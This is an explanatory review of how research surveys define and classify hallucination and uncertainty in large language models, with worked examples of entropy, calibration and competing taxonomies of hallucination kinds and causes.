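# How surveys classify hallucination and uncertainty in large language models

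## What are hallucination and uncertainty in a language model, and which surveys classify them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its output is usually fluent, whether or not it is true. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for fluent output that is factually wrong or that lacks support in the material the user supplied. Researchers in a related field, *uncertainty quantification* (UQ), compute scores for how uncertain a model is about a question or an answer. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the subject with a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which a system computes a confidence score for an answer and replaces the answer with "I do not know" if the score is below a threshold.

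Hallucination and uncertainty each have many surveys. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) compares eleven earlier surveys of hallucination, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) compares seventeen surveys, benchmarks and position papers on uncertainty. The works they compare often put the same error or method under different headings, partly because they define basic terms differently.

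### From a question to an answer

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks who the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was. The model answers "Queen Urraca of Castile", but the correct answer is Dulce of Barcelona.

To produce such an answer, the model cuts the question into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, a *feed-forward network* processes each position separately, and both add their results to the vector at each position, called the *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function rescales those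 numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

A *decoding* rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation until it generates an end marker or reaches a length limit. If x is the question and y an answer of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

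p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose the four tokens "Queen", "Urraca", "of" and "Castile" had the invented probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.98 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.26. A longer answer tends to score lower even if each token is just as probable, because it multiplies more factors below 1. Many methods therefore correct for length, for instance by using the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is about 0.72 here.

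Liang and colleagues identify four points on this path where a method can take measurements. The first is the separate update that each attention head or feed-forward network adds. The second is the hidden state, which is the sum of those updates, and the third is the token probabilities. The fourth is the distribution over *meanings*, which a method typically estimates by drawing several answers and grouping those that mean the same. If seven of ten answers name Urraca in any wording, two name Dulce and one names somebody else, the distribution is roughly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

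Each step loses information. The hidden state no longer shows which component contributed what, and a distribution over meanings no longer shows the wording. Whether the loss matters depends on the question. In one of Liang and colleagues' illustrations, the sampled answers to a mathematics question all agree on the same wrong result, so the spread of meanings is low even though the hidden state lies near a direction that marks uncertainty. In the other, the model answers an opinion question, and the token probabilities spread over many phrasings of a single stance. Both examples come from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and don't show how common such cases are.

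The choice of uncertainty measure also depends on what a service returns, and many commercial services return only text. Their users can still sample several answers to the same question or ask the model how confident it is.

### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" came to language research from computer vision. According to Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, it first had a favourable sense there and covered techniques such as adding plausible detail to a low-resolution image. They define hallucination in language generation as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition suits the tasks they review, such as summarisation and translation, because those tasks supply a source. They acknowledge that, under this definition, a true statement can count as a hallucination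 if the source does not contain it.

The question about Afonso II comes with no source. General-purpose chatbots receive many such questions, so surveys of large language models widened the definition. Zhang and colleagues include conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text and with established knowledge of the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) revised the older scheme for similar reasons. It distinguishes *factuality*, agreement with facts about the world, from *faithfulness*, agreement with the user's instructions, the supplied text and the output's own reasoning.

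Papers still disagree about what counts as hallucination. Zhang and colleagues include all unverifiable content to keep the standard workable, although they concede that some unverifiable content, such as an idea for a research paper, may be useful. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines hallucination more narrowly, as a *confident* incorrect response, so it counts "I don't know" as an expression of uncertainty instead. By its count, only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define the term through confident incorrectness. Zhang and colleagues also exclude refusals, listing "Sorry, I don't know" as a separate problem called under-informativeness.

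Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, relate these definitions by treating hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that the user can observe. They recover earlier definitions by changing which "world" serves as the reference. In the Afonso example, "Urraca of Castile" is a hallucination when judged against the historical record. If the user had supplied a mistaken genealogy that named Urraca and asked for a summary, the same words would be faithful to the source but still false. An error label therefore needs to specify what the output should have matched.

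### Uncertainty, confidence and calibration

A score can describe a question alone or a particular answer to it. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) write U(x) for a score that depends only on the question x, and U(x, y) for one that also depends on a particular answer y. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, but they call the question's score uncertainty, U(x), and the answer's score *confidence*, C(x, s), where s is the generated text.

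A common measure of the first kind is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The simplest measure of the second kind is the probability of the answer itself. Three invented cases show how the two can come apart:

| Probabilities of the possible answers | Entropy of the question | Answer given | Its probability |
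|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 bit | either one | 0.5 |
| 0.6, and forty others at 0.01 each | 3.10 bits | the most likely | 0.6 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 bits | the less likely, by chance | 0.1 |

The second question is far more uncertain than the first, but its answer has higher confidence. In the third case, uncertainty is low, but the sampler has drawn the unlikely answer. Liu and colleagues point out that low uncertainty with low confidence is notably more common in text generation than in ordinary classification, because language models usually sample their output. Treating low confidence as high uncertainty amounts to using the formula U(x) = −max C(x, s), which depends only on the most probable answer and not on how the rest of the probability is spread.

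Not every survey separates confidence from uncertainty. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, call them two facets of one principle. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, treat them as "mostly interchangeable" for simplicity, while noting that some researchers separate them. Xia and colleagues take an intermediate position. They picture the possible responses as a bell curve whose variance is the uncertainty, then define an overall confidence, which is the inverse of the variance, and a separate confidence for each response.

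Liang and colleagues separate the terms on a different ground. Uncertainty, in their usage, is the dispersion of the model's predictions, and nothing outside the model can make it right or wrong. Confidence is a belief that the answer is correct, so it has a truth to answer to. This is the more useful convention when the aim is to compare methods, because a score that measures dispersion well may still be a poor guide to errors. (Surveys also divide uncertainty by origin, into *aleatoric* uncertainty from ambiguity or randomness and *epistemic* uncertainty from missing knowledge.)

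*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are correct. Geng and colleagues give the example that events to which a model assigns a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies P(answer is correct | confidence = q) = q for every q. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose one bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.75, and another has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.55. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

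A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for catching mistakes. If a model is right 67% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.67, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Scores of 0.99 for every correct answer and 0.98 for every wrong one rank the answers perfectly, but they are far too high for the wrong answers. Geng and colleagues call scores that rank answers "relative" and calibrated scores "absolute."

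### Axes and categories

An *axis* is a question used to sort things in a taxonomy, and a *category* is one of the possible answers. "Is it a novel or a cookbook?" is one axis for books, and "Is it a hardback or a paperback?" is another. A shop with three shelves marked novels, cookbooks and paperbacks has mixed the two axes, so a paperback novel belongs on two shelves.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) uses separate columns to classify methods by the access they need and the idea behind them. White-box methods need the model's probabilities or internal values, while black-box methods need only the generated text. Methods that ask the model to assess its own answer, which the benchmark calls *reflexive*, can be either. For example, P(True) is white-box because it asks the model whether its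 answer is true and reads the probability of the token "True". A reflexive method that asks for a confidence level in words or numbers is black-box.

A single list of classes cannot separate uncertainty methods cleanly if the classes are defined by different criteria. Shorinwa and colleagues divide methods into token-level, self-verbalised, semantic-similarity and mechanistic-interpretability classes. The token-level and mechanistic-interpretability classes are named for the part of the model that a method reads, and the other two for what it does with the text. *Semantic entropy* draws several answers, groups them by meaning and uses their token probabilities to compute the entropy over the groups, so it fits both the token-level and semantic-similarity classes. A survey with such a list has to place the method in one of them by convention, and another survey may choose the other.

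A hallucination can also be classified in two ways at once. Alansari and Luqman write that a factuality hallucination may be intrinsic or extrinsic. "Factuality" describes what the output fails to match, while "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe whether it contradicts the reference or only goes beyond it.

Using separate axes does not remove every double label. Liu and colleagues use two axes, computational cost and the dimension of uncertainty, but they label some methods "parameter + prediction", which combines two values from the second axis. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has entries such as "input/decoding" in its column for sources. These double labels occur because the categories overlap, so adding another column would not remove them.

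### The surveys

Three other recent works cover hallucination in general: *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), and the chapter *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026). Brunello's chapter starts from the finding that the literature has no single definition of the term. For uncertainty, *LM-Polygraph* (Fadeeva and colleagues, 2023) released the software that the later benchmark is built on. Where the table gives two years for a work, the first is the year of the earliest version and the second is the year of publication.

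| Work | Year | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 2022; 2023 | Hallucination in text-generation tasks, such as summarisation, dialogue and translation |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2023; 2025 | Hallucination in large language models, mainly conflicts with facts |
| Huang and colleagues | 2023; 2025 | Types, causes, detection and mitigation of hallucination |
| *Loki's Dance of Illusions* | 2025 | General survey of hallucination |
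| Cossio | 2025 | Definitions and types of hallucination |
| Alansari and Luqman | 2025 | Causes of hallucination at each stage of development; detection and mitigation |
| Liu, Gangal and colleagues | 2025 | Earlier definitions of hallucination and a unified one |
| Brunello | 2026 | Definitions, causes, detection and mitigation of hallucination |
| Geng and colleagues | 2023; 2024 | Confidence estimation and calibration |
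| Fadeeva and colleagues | 2023 | Software for UQ in text generation |
| Vashurin and colleagues | 2024; 2025 | Benchmark of UQ methods on eleven tasks |
| Shorinwa and colleagues | 2024; 2025 | UQ methods and their applications, including robotics |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 2025 | UQ and calibration, by cost and dimension of uncertainty |
| Xia and colleagues | 2025 | UQ while the model is answering |
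| Kang and colleagues | 2025; 2026 | UQ as a detector of hallucination in question answering |
| Ou and colleagues | 2026 | Sources of uncertainty; a test of 21 UQ methods |
| Liang and colleagues | 2026 | Where in the computation UQ methods take their readings |

Zhang and colleagues posted the first version of their survey in September 2023 and the latest two years later, in September 2025, the year *Computational Linguistics* published it. *ACM Computing Surveys* published Ji and colleagues' survey in March 2023, and *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* published Huang and colleagues' in January 2025. The benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues appeared in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2025. The two 2026 works on uncertainty quantification, by Ou and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, are preprints.

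Surveys leave out some topics because of their scope, not because they judge them unimportant or ineffective. Xia and colleagues leave out calibration techniques and concentrate on methods that need neither extra data nor changes to the model, so a classifier trained on labelled answers falls outside their main categories however well it works. Kang and colleagues exclude interactive agents, although they acknowledge that studies of them have significant research value.

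## What kinds of hallucination do the surveys distinguish?

Most labels for hallucination come from three schemes. In 2020, summarisation researchers divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. In September 2023, Zhang and colleagues sorted them by what the output conflicts with. Two months later, Huang and colleagues divided them into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. Later surveys often present two of these schemes side by side.

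### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often summarisation systems hallucinate when summarising BBC news articles. Each article's reference summary was a one-sentence introduction written by a journalist. A stretch of words counted as a hallucination if the article did not support it. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count.

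An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material from the article, and an *extrinsic* one adds material that the article does not contain. One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. One system's summary referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is intrinsic, because the article mentions both Khan and the office, but the summary connects them wrongly. Another system called the winner "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic, because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

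Some extrinsic hallucinations are true. A third system added that the election was in 2016, which was correct but not in the article. The journalist's own summary also added the year. Maynez and colleagues call such cases *factual hallucinations* and accept them if they improve a summary.

In the study, trained annotators judged five summaries of each of 500 articles, four by systems and one by the journalist. Three annotators judged each summary. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The systems were far weaker than current models, so these rates are only of historical interest, but they help explain why researchers came to distrust unsupported additions in general. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats extrinsic hallucination with caution even though it can be true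 and helpful.

Ji and colleagues extended the two labels, intrinsic and extrinsic, from summarisation to dialogue, question answering, translation and the description of data tables. In one of their examples, a Chinese sentence means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday." The translation "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is intrinsic, and "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is extrinsic.

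Ji and colleagues also changed the definitions slightly. Maynez and colleagues base the labels on where the material came from, while Ji and colleagues base them on how the output relates to the source. In the later version, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither supported nor contradicted by it. The two versions usually give the same label, but one system described Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate", which Maynez and colleagues label intrinsic because the words and concepts come from the article. The article does not establish whether Goldsmith had stood before, so the description fits Ji and colleagues' definition of extrinsic better. Most later surveys use Ji and colleagues' wording.

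*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a program can sometimes find a contradiction by comparing the output with the source, but checking an addition often requires outside evidence. For example, if an article places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and its summary places it in Rome, comparing the two texts reveals the error. If the summary adds that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest, someone has to check the claim against another source.

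### Conflicts with the input, the context and the facts

Zhang and colleagues designed their three kinds for models that handle summaries, conversation and factual questions alike.

An *input-conflicting* hallucination is output that conflicts with the user's instruction or with any text the user supplied to work on. In the survey's example, the user asks for a summary of a passage about a friend named Hill, and the summary calls the friend Lucas.

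*Context-conflicting* hallucination contradicts something the model wrote earlier. For example, a model asked about the NBA commissioner first describes Adam Silver, then calls him Stern, his predecessor's name.

*Fact-conflicting* hallucination contradicts established knowledge or makes claims that such knowledge cannot verify. The wrong answer about the mother of Afonso II belongs here.

Input-conflicting hallucination includes unsupported additions to the input as well as contradictions of it. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model answered "Eihei-ji", which the paragraphs did not mention. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination. The older scheme would classify an unsupported addition as extrinsic.

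Zhang and colleagues devote most of their survey to fact-conflicting hallucination, one of the scheme's three kinds. Researchers had already studied the other two at length in older text-generation systems. Errors of fact also do more damage in practice, and they are harder to check because no single authority covers every question a user might ask.

Papers define "context" differently. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, it refers to the model's own earlier output. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses the same three labels but defines context-conflicting hallucination as a contradiction of contextual information the user provided, which Zhang and colleagues would call input-conflicting. Readers comparing error counts from two papers therefore need to check the definitions even if the labels match.

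### Factuality and faithfulness

The intrinsic and extrinsic labels don't suit questions that come without a source text. If a user asks only who Afonso II's mother was, a correct answer goes beyond the supplied text just as much as a wrong one. Researchers on question answering had already met this problem, and according to Ji and colleagues, they mainly studied intrinsic hallucination with world knowledge as the "source". This approach becomes awkward when the user also supplies a document, because an answer may agree with the document but contradict world knowledge.

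Another difficulty, which Brunello points out, is that the intrinsic and extrinsic labels do not cover failures to follow instructions, even though instructions are now central to most uses of language models. Checking whether a response obeys an instruction is a different task from checking whether its content is correct, and a response can fail both.

Huang and colleagues say they proposed a new taxonomy because large language models are open-ended and general-purpose. It divides hallucination into two main kinds, factuality and faithfulness, each with subtypes. Both terms were already in use. Maynez and colleagues had distinguished faithfulness to a document from factuality. Ji and colleagues adopted the distinction, but noted that some researchers treated the source text itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing.

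The names of the factual subtypes differ between versions of the survey. The first version, of 9 November 2023, uses *factual inconsistency* and *factual fabrication*. The revision of 19 November 2024, which became the 2025 journal article, renames factual inconsistency to *factual contradiction* and divides both subtypes further. In the table below, the relation error and overclaim examples are invented, and the others come from Brunello.

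| Journal version | First version | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction: entity error | Factual inconsistency | The output names the wrong person, place or thing | "Yuri Gagarin was the first person to land on the Moon" |
| Factual contradiction: relation error | Factual inconsistency | The output misstates how two things are related | "Dulce of Barcelona was the sister of Afonso II" |
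| Factual fabrication: unverifiable claim | Factual fabrication | No available source can confirm the claim | Unicorns roamed the plains of Atlantis around 10,000 BC |
| Factual fabrication: overclaim | Factual fabrication | The output presents a subjective view as generally valid | "Everyone agrees that the Eiffel Tower is Europe's finest building" |
| Instruction inconsistency | Same name | The output does not do what the user asked | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model answers in English that it is Paris |
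| Context inconsistency | Same name | The output conflicts with text the user supplied | The text gives the tower's height as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and the answer is 1,083 metres |
| Logical inconsistency | Same name | The output's reasoning conflicts with itself | A solution correctly calculates that 3 apples remain, then continues with 6 |

The new name makes the scheme easier to read because "inconsistency" appears only under faithfulness in the journal version. In the first version, it appeared in the names of both factual and faithfulness errors. Brunello's chapter of April 2026 still uses the old name, "factual inconsistency", for the category that Alansari and Luqman call "factual contradiction" in their survey of October 2025.

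The older scheme is still used alongside the new one. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, has a separate set of tests for intrinsic hallucination, judged against the context that the user provides. According to the paper, researchers know this kind relatively well because earlier language models already performed well on tasks with a source text, and because the source provides a clear standard for checking the output.

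### What newer surveys keep, add and drop

Alansari and Luqman keep both the older intrinsic–extrinsic division and Huang and colleagues' main scheme, but drop the finer factual subtypes. They also apply the intrinsic and extrinsic labels to questions without a source document, comparing the model's answer with the known correct answer, or "ground truth", instead. In their example, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. They call the answer "Charles Dickens" intrinsic because it contradicts the ground truth. An answer that names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797 is extrinsic, because the ground truth doesn't include the date.

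*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* adds far more. Cossio begins with the same two divisions and then lists further kinds, for a total of fourteen rows in the summary table. Some of the additions are:

- *temporal disorientation*, such as the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016
- *ethical violations*, such as a false accusation against a professor that cites a non-existent article
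- *amalgamated hallucinations*, in which the model wrongly merges several facts or conditions from one prompt
- *nonsensical responses*, which are irrelevant to the prompt
- hallucinations specific to a task, such as writing code or describing an image.

These categories overlap because they classify errors by different criteria. "Temporal" describes an error's subject, "ethical" describes its consequences, and "code generation" describes the task. The claim about Murakami and the accusation against the professor, for example, are also factual errors. Cossio cites shares of 19% for logical errors, 12% for temporal ones and 6% for ethical ones, but such shares depend on which label takes priority when an error fits more than one category. The longer list is more useful for designing tests for a particular field, such as law or medicine, than for counting errors.

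Cossio also adds a condition to the definition of "extrinsic". As in the older definition, the input can neither support nor refute the output, but the output must also be inconsistent with the model's training data. A true fact that appears in the training data but not in the user's document is therefore extrinsic under the older definition but not under Cossio's. Outsiders often cannot inspect the training data, so they may be unable to apply the label.

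*Loki's Dance of Illusions* treats logical inconsistency as a third main kind of hallucination instead of a type of faithfulness hallucination. Under its formal definitions, a response contains a *factual* hallucination if it makes a statement outside the set of all true statements about the world. It contains a *faithfulness* hallucination if it does not satisfy an instruction or constraint in the query. It contains a *logical* inconsistency if two of its propositions contradict each other.

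One response can meet all three conditions. In the survey's example, a user asks for Joe Biden's achievements as president. The response makes a factual error by dating the start of his presidency to 2020 instead of January 2021. It also contradicts itself and fails to answer the request by presenting a tariff policy from Donald Trump's term as part of Biden's record. According to the survey, the boundaries between its kinds of hallucination are not always distinct.

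Its most unusual addition is *procedural hallucination*, in which every statement in a response is true but the model reached it through bad reasoning or without evidence. The idea is reasonable, since a lucky guess is little reason to trust the next answer. But the formal definition is too broad, because it requires only that no single training instance supports any of the statements. If one document gives a woman's year of birth and another gives her age when she won a prize, a model that correctly works out the year of the prize would count as hallucinating.

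Brunello adds no new kinds but draws a helpful parallel between the schemes. Factual inconsistency resembles intrinsic hallucination, except that the output contradicts the world instead of a source text. Factual fabrication resembles extrinsic hallucination in the same way. The main labels then fit a small grid:

| Reference | The output contradicts it | The output goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
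| Text the user supplied | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Knowledge of the world | Factual contradiction | Factual fabrication |

Almost every survey makes this grid's distinction between errors judged against the supplied material and errors judged against facts about the world, whatever it calls them. Most also separate claims that contradict the reference from claims that it doesn't support, although Zhang and colleagues include both kinds in input-conflicting hallucination and in fact-conflicting hallucination.

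Failures to follow instructions and self-contradictions do not fit the grid, and the surveys agree less about them. Self-contradiction has moved around the most:

| Survey | Where self-contradiction belongs |
|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | No kind of its own |
| Zhang and colleagues | A main kind, context-conflicting |
| Huang and colleagues; Alansari and Luqman; Brunello | A subtype of faithfulness, logical inconsistency |
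| Cossio | Part of intrinsic hallucination, and also a separate kind |
| *Loki's Dance of Illusions* | A main kind, logical inconsistency |

Self-contradiction is hard to classify because the output conflicts with another part of itself, rather than with the user's text or the world. It counts as unfaithful only if faithfulness includes consistency within the output.

A few surveys organise the subject differently. *Cognitive Mirage*, an August 2024 workshop paper by Ye, Liu and colleagues, sorts hallucinations by task, such as translation, dialogue and summarisation. Some labels apply only to one task, such as subject, relation and object hallucination in *knowledge graphs*, which are databases of facts in the form subject–relation–object. The paper still uses intrinsic, extrinsic, faithfulness and factualness to define hallucination before it turns to tasks. *Rethinking Hallucinations*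 (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its taxonomy on cognitive science and compares hallucinations with errors in human language processing.

### Taxonomies of causes

Many surveys also classify hallucinations by cause, describing how an output came about rather than the output itself. Readers can easily confuse causes with kinds when the two appear on neighbouring pages, sometimes with similar names. Brunello, for example, presents Huang and colleagues' kinds and then a scheme by Wang and colleagues (2023) that classifies hallucinations by the component at fault. "Logical inconsistency" is a kind in the first scheme, and "reasoning errors" are a cause in the second.

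Hallucinations of the same kind can have different causes. The wrong answer about Afonso II is fact-conflicting whether the training data contained the mistake, the correct fact was too rare for the model to learn, or the model gave the right name the highest probability but the sampler drew a different one. A reader can identify the kind by checking the answer against a reliable genealogy, but finding the cause requires examining the training data or running the model again under different conditions. For example, if greedy decoding produces the right name, sampling contributed to the error.

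The surveys divide causes as follows:

| Scheme | Groups of causes |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Data; training; inference (the stage when the model answers) |
| Ye and colleagues | Data collection; knowledge gap; optimisation process |
| Alansari and Luqman | Data collection and preparation; architecture; pre-training; fine-tuning; evaluation; inference |
| Cossio | Data; model; prompt |
| Brunello | Training data; training and inference procedure; architecture |
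| Wang and colleagues, in Brunello's account | Model; retrieval; inference |

Most of these schemes include data as a category, and how it causes errors is easiest to see in summarisation. Ji and colleagues call the main problem *source-reference divergence*, meaning that the reference summary a model learns to imitate contains information that the source does not. The journalists' introductions in Maynez and colleagues' study often contained such information. A model trained on such summaries can learn to add details of its own, even though each summary is true.

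Wang and colleagues include retrieval because many systems now search for documents and give them to the model along with the question. The model may misread a document, lose track of the question when the document is long, or repeat misinformation from it. Their scheme therefore covers errors that a list limited to causes in the model's development would miss. Cossio's "prompt" group also covers causes outside the model, such as false details that a user plants in a question.

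The surveys also classify causes inconsistently. *Exposure bias* usually refers to a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, but in use it continues its own output, so an early mistake can lead to more. Cossio lists this under training processes, within the "model" group, and Ye and colleagues put it under the optimisation process. According to Brunello, Wang and colleagues treat exposure bias as an inference-level cause and use the term for a tendency to produce output like the majority of the training text, including its gender stereotypes.

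Some entries appear in both types of taxonomy. Cossio lists adversarial attacks, in which the model repeats or elaborates on fabricated details in a prompt, both as a form of factual error and as a prompt-related cause. They fit better as a cause, because the resulting false statements look the same as those that occur without an attack.

Researchers have tried from the start to link particular kinds of hallucination to particular causes. Maynez and colleagues suspected that a model would be prone to intrinsic hallucination if it represented the article poorly, and to extrinsic hallucination if its text-generating part made too little use of the article. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* discusses the causes of each of its three kinds separately and describes a possible trade-off between two of them. Fine-tuning teaches models to follow instructions, which should reduce faithfulness hallucinations,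 but it also encourages detailed, definite answers, which can make a model overconfident and so increase factual hallucinations. Combining all kinds of hallucination in a single figure could hide both changes.

Cossio summarises a more general explanation from computability theory, a proof in the paper *Hallucination Is Inevitable*. The proof treats the truth as a function f that assigns one correct output to every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's for at least one input. The proof lists the models at all their stages of training and builds an f that differs from each of them on at least one input, so every model on the list hallucinates.

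This shows that no computable model can be right under every possible truth, but not how often a model will be wrong about the questions people actually ask. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f assigns a different output. Since f only separates correct outputs from incorrect ones, the theorem applies equally to a misread document and an invented fact. It therefore cannot explain why a model produces one more often than the other.

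## Does the same error get the same label in every survey?

The table below labels the same invented outputs under each survey's scheme, following that survey's definitions and examples. The first four outputs come from a model's summaries of this passage: "Marie Curie, a native of Kraków, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911." The passage is accurate except that Curie came from Warsaw, not Kraków. The last four outputs answer questions that came with no source.

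| Output | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the passage: "Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1921" | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting; also fact-conflicting | Context inconsistency; also factual contradiction |
| Adds a true fact: "Curie shared the Physics prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel" | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting | Context inconsistency |
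| Repeats the passage's mistake: "Curie came from Kraków" | No label | Fact-conflicting | Factual contradiction |
| Silently corrects the mistake: "Curie came from Warsaw" | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting | Context inconsistency |
| Wrong answer with no source: "Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1921" | Intrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Fact-conflicting | Factual contradiction |
| Invented citation: "See P. Hartmann, 'Curie's Lost Notebooks', *Annals of Radium History*, 1987" | Extrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Fact-conflicting | Factual fabrication |
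| Self-contradicting reasoning: "1911 − 1867 = 44, so Curie was 46 when she won the Chemistry prize" | No kind of its own | Context-conflicting; also fact-conflicting | Logical inconsistency; also factual contradiction |
| Out of date: "Four women have won the Nobel Prize in Physics" | Intrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Fact-conflicting | Factual contradiction |

In the summary, the year 1921 is false and also contradicts the passage. Factuality and faithfulness are measured separately, so one sentence can fail both. A study that allows only one label per error therefore needs a rule for choosing between them. When 1921 appears without a passage, only world knowledge can show that it is wrong.

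The sentence about Becquerel is true, but the passage does not support it. Zhang and colleagues count unsupported additions as input-conflicting, as their example about Steve Jobs's mentor shows. Huang and colleagues illustrate context inconsistency with a contradiction, but they also apply the label when a model assumes a nurse is female although the user's text does not mention gender. Their label therefore seems to cover additions too.

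The passage gives the birthplace as Kraków, but the correct answer is Warsaw. Under Ji and colleagues' scheme, only Warsaw counts as a hallucination, because it is unfaithful to the passage. The other two schemes have a label for each answer, so naming either city can count as a hallucination. A model can avoid both labels by leaving out the birthplace or pointing out that the passage is mistaken.

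The invented citation counts as a fabrication because no source confirms it. But if the journal existed and its index didn't list the article, the index would contradict the citation. Whether the error is labeled a fabrication or a contradiction therefore depends partly on how thoroughly someone checks.

In the calculation of Curie's age, the conclusion conflicts with the step before it and is also false, since she was 44. The count of women laureates was correct until Anne L'Huillier won the Physics prize in October 2023. Cossio would call the old count temporal disorientation, a category that includes outdated facts.

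Labels also change when one survey borrows an example from another. Zhang and colleagues use the switch from Adam Silver to Stern to illustrate context-conflicting hallucination, but Cossio uses it to illustrate a nonsensical response. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a text places the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but a summary places it in central Africa's mountain ranges. In Cossio's version, the text gives only "Central Africa", so the mountains are an added detail. Both surveys treat the case as an inconsistency with the context, but Cossio's wording changes it from intrinsic to extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definitions.

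### "Extrinsic" and "context"

Much of the disagreement comes from two words. The true statement about Becquerel shows how the meaning of *extrinsic* has shifted:

| Work | What makes an output extrinsic | Is the Becquerel statement extrinsic? |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | The source can neither support nor contradict it | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, describing the older scheme | It is unverifiable from the source "or external knowledge bases" | No, because an encyclopaedia confirms it |
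| *HalluLens* | It is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it | No, if the training data contain the fact |
| Cossio, in the abstract | It is inconsistent with "training data or reality" | No |

*HalluLens* also widens *intrinsic* to include output that the input does not support, so the Becquerel statement is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition but intrinsic under that of *HalluLens*. Cossio's phrase "training data or reality" is also a problem because the two can disagree. For example, the old count of women laureates may match a model's training data but no longer be correct.

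*AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of published definitions, includes another definition, in which extrinsic hallucinations "ignore the input altogether".

Because of these differences, experimental results reported under the same label may not be comparable. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the *HalluLens* definitions. Its extrinsic tests ask for short answers and long articles on Wikipedia topics, and check whether models decline questions about things that do not exist. Maynez and colleagues' extrinsic rates measured additions to news articles, so comparing the two sets of figures would not show whether models have improved.

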